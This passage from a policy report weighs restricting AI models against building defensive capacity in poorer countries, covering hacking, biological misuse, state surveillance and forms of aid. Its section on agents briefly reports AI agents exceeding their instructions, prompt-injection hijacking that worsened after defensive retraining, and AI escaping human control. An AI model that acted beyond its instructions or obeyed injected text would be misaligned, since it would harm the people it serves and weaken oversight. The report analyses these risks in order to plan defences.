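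Attackers can use the same methods. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working attacks on the Linux operating system for about $1.2 million, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Each could give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. During the ten-day test, other contributors repaired just over 100 flaws of this kind. OpenAI was reporting what it found, but a criminal group with a similar model would not.

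How much a restriction helps depends on whether the withheld model is better than those criminals can already use. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding it hardly lowers *a*. But finding flaws is only part of an attack, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. The restriction probably did more to prevent complete attacks than to keep flaws secret.

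A poorly defended hospital can still improve its security cheaply. Hackaday noted that of roughly 95,000 software flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the American government's list of flaws attackers were known to have used. A technician who fixed those first could prevent many attacks with a small fraction of the work. The list may become a less useful guide as attacks get cheaper, because it includes a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

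Some protection depends on knowing what to do rather than on having a software fix. Hackaday reported that in October two major suppliers of Linux had still not fixed a serious network flaw, about two weeks after the system's own developers had fixed it. Administrators could meanwhile protect their systems by switching off the faulty feature with one command and restarting the affected services. A hospital without a system administrator would probably never have heard of this workaround.

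Other protections cost money. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that SonicWall was telling customers to immediately replace an old generation of its firewalls, which filter traffic entering a network. A hospital that cannot afford a new firewall gains little from a course on installing updates.

Capacity-building could eventually replace much of what a restriction does against hacking, at least for software that somebody maintains. It cannot do so in the first months after a new capability appears, when the weakest countries depend most on the restriction because they have few other defences.

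### Biological misuse

Very few groups would try to start an epidemic, but one success could be disastrous. Suppose one of 100 hostile groups can release a dangerous pathogen, defences would stop one attempt in five, and a successful attempt causes 1,000 units of harm. H is then 800. If a published model enabled one more group to do it, H would double to 1,600, and defences would have to stop three attempts in five to bring it back to 800.

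Public health systems probably could not improve that much in a year or two. The clearest recent evidence comes from natural outbreaks, and even there the benefit of preparedness is hard to separate from the benefits of wealth and good government. Someone who designs a pathogen to spread could also choose one that existing tests don't detect and existing vaccines don't protect against.

Toner, who says she is not an expert, offers a sketch of possible measures: stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease better and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She also mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a model's instructions into a pathogen. Screening lowers a without restricting AI, so a donor could help laboratories and suppliers in poorer countries screen orders and leave their access to models unchanged. Screening would work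 less well if buyers could go to a supplier that did not screen.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that a developer can no longer restrain terrorists once they can run its dangerous model on their own hardware. Governments can then rely only on police work, public health and controls on materials. Capacity-building is therefore a poor substitute for withholding the few models that could give expert help with a pathogen. It is still worth funding, because the restriction may fail and epidemics also happen naturally.

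### Harm by states

Withholding a hacking model does less to stop a state, which may have its own engineers and ways of finding flaws. Help Net Security reported in November that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's server-management software since at least early September, more than two months before the maker released a fix. Installing updates promptly would not have helped before then. It might have helped to have staff who noticed the intruder, or a network that limited what one breached machine could reach.

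Donors can teach these skills, but a small ministry is unlikely to keep out a determined intelligence service. Capacity-building may do more to limit what an intruder takes than to lower the chance of a break-in.

Restriction may work better at the frontier, where Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit who builds the largest computing clusters. Such controls might therefore delay a rival state's most advanced model, but they would not keep an existing level of hacking ability from that state for long.

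A government can also use AI against its own citizens, in which case aid may strengthen the attacker. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that AI can make surveillance cheaper relative to providing public services. A ruler who can cheaply watch and manipulate citizens has less need to win their support by governing well. Automation could also make the ruler less dependent on citizens' work, and so less willing to listen to them.

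Under a repressive government, the defences against abuse are courts, journalists and officials who can refuse an order, and a software update cannot supply them. Rethink Priorities finds that tools for collecting taxes or detecting fraud help mainly where institutions already work reasonably well. Elsewhere, a government may install them to look well run without changing how it behaves. Technical aid without conditions therefore cannot replace a refusal to sell surveillance systems to such a government, and it could make matters worse.

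### AI systems acting outside their instructions

The formula fits badly when nobody intends any harm. N would have to stand for the number of AI agents running, and a for the share that exceed their instructions and can do serious damage. Restricting which countries can build advanced agents might lower N slightly, but the leading developers would still run a great many of them.

Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version of this danger, in which organisations hand more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. Governments could avoid some of the risk by forbidding automation in certain roles until a system has proved trustworthy. They could defend against it by requiring a person to approve important decisions, and remedy harm by removing the system that caused it and sharing reports of what went wrong.

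A health ministry could adopt some of these rules without owning any advanced chips. For example, it could forbid an AI system from changing a patient's treatment unless a doctor agrees. The rule helps only if the doctor has time to read the case and the confidence to disagree. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely on AI to check other AI's work because it becomes too difficult for them to judge.

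The evidence from 2026 gives only limited grounds for confidence. Hugging Face was able to fight back against OpenAI's agents in July, but it had not kept them out. Help Net Security reported a study of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Researchers retrained agents on a larger collection of these attacks, and the agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests, so more training in defence does not always raise d.

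Toner says her argument for adaptation does not cover AI that is more capable than people and escapes human control, because nobody has experience adapting to that. Better-defended hospitals could contain some accidents with today's AI agents, but they could not replace safety testing and limits at the companies that build the most advanced systems, whichever country they are in.

### Separating useful from dangerous capability

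Donors can provide much of the AI that poorer countries want while passing on little that could be misused. Dennis and colleagues expect tools built for a single purpose, in fields such as health or farming, to raise fewer dual-use concerns than general-purpose models. For example, a system that forecasts rain for maize growers is of little use to a hacker.

Useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate in general-purpose models. Bernardi and colleagues describe a "Use-Misuse Tradeoff", in which removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder terrorists but also scientists and students who want to fight disease. Dennis and colleagues think it might be possible to share a system without the abilities most relevant to national security, but expect this to be difficult and to reduce the benefits.

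The difficulty is clearest with hacking. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came out a week later with new safeguards, but the June order showed that a government may be unwilling to rely on them.

The model's owner can keep it and share the results instead of dividing it. An approved team could run a restricted model on the hospital's records program and give the firm finished repairs. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, already does something similar commercially. It lets paying customers install repairs written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security. A small clinic should probably wait for the check, since a bad repair could stop its computers just as an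 attack could.

Repairs can also leak information that helps attackers, as Epoch AI's tests with Firefox showed. Google has found at least one criminal or espionage operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new repair into a working attack. The team would therefore have to help the clinics install repairs quickly.

It would also need people who know the program. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier expects Mythos to be weakest on software unlike the popular programs in its training data, such as regional banking systems and the software inside medical devices. An attacker who understands such a system could make up for the model's weakness, so Schneier recommends giving access to specialists as well as large companies. The engineers who wrote the records program are specialists of this kind, even if they are unknown outside the region.

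### Ranking the forms of help

The table lists seven forms of help, from least to most likely to assist attackers. Dennis and colleagues discuss most of them but don't rank them. The order is this report's judgement and isn't based on measurement.

| Form of help | Protection within about two years | Leakage to attackers | What the giver can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for regulators | Modest | Very low | Future courses only |
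| Money | High if it pays for defenders | Low, but depends on what it buys | Future payments |
| Defensive tools | High | Low for repairs and backups, higher for flaw-finding tools | Updates and subscriptions |
| Hosted access to a model | High if staff can use it | Moderate, since the developer can watch for misuse | All of it, at once |
| Computing | Modest | Moderate if rented, higher if the recipient owns the chips | Rented computing, but rarely chips |
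| Know-how for training models | Low | High, but slow to matter without chips | Nothing already taught |
| Model weights | High if staff can run the model | Highest for a dangerous model | Nothing |

Defensive tools would protect the hospital soonest, followed closely by money to employ a technician. Hosted access and model weights come next, because they are useful only to someone who can act on the results. Computing and training for regulators would help the hospital less directly. Know-how for training models comes last, though it might be the most valuable help to a government that wants its own AI industry.

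A recipient can spend money on whatever is missing, but for the same reason the donor cannot be sure it will improve security. Rethink Priorities recommends paying for AI tools together with the local staff and infrastructure that make them work. A grant that covers both a backup system and the person who tests it would follow this advice.

Rented computing is safer for the giver than donated chips because a cloud company can reduce or end a customer's access. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the company could also classify customers' activity to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Sharing know-how poses less risk of leakage than sharing weights because know-how has limited value by itself. An engineer who has learned to train a frontier model still needs data and thousands of chips, while someone with a model's weights can start using it the same day.

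The order also changes over time. Publishing the weights of a model that nobody else can match may help attackers a great deal, but sharing a model when criminals can already download an equivalent gives them almost no extra help. A donor should therefore compare each form of help with what attackers already have. A tool that was too dangerous to share in April might be safe to give to every hospital a year later, and withholding it then would hurt only the defenders.

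### Safe for the giver, insecure for the receiver

Hosted access appeals to suppliers because they can end misuse at once, but the same control makes the recipient's access insecure. After the American order of June 2026 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, a hospital that relied on Fable 5 to monitor its network could have lost that protection by the next shift. If the supplier shares the model's weights instead, a ministry can keep running its copy through any dispute, but the supplier cannot stop a criminal with a copy from doing the same.

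Some arrangements reduce the conflict without removing it. A ministry could use a hosted model for difficult security work and keep an ordinary open-weight model for tasks that must continue if access ends. Suppliers could promise notice before ending access, except when they have evidence of misuse, though a government order might override the promise.

Training for regulators, installed repairs and tested backups largely avoid the problem. The giver cannot take them back, but has little reason to want to, since they are almost useless to an attacker. The hospital would keep them even if its government fell out with every AI supplier, as long as it could still pay the people who maintain them.
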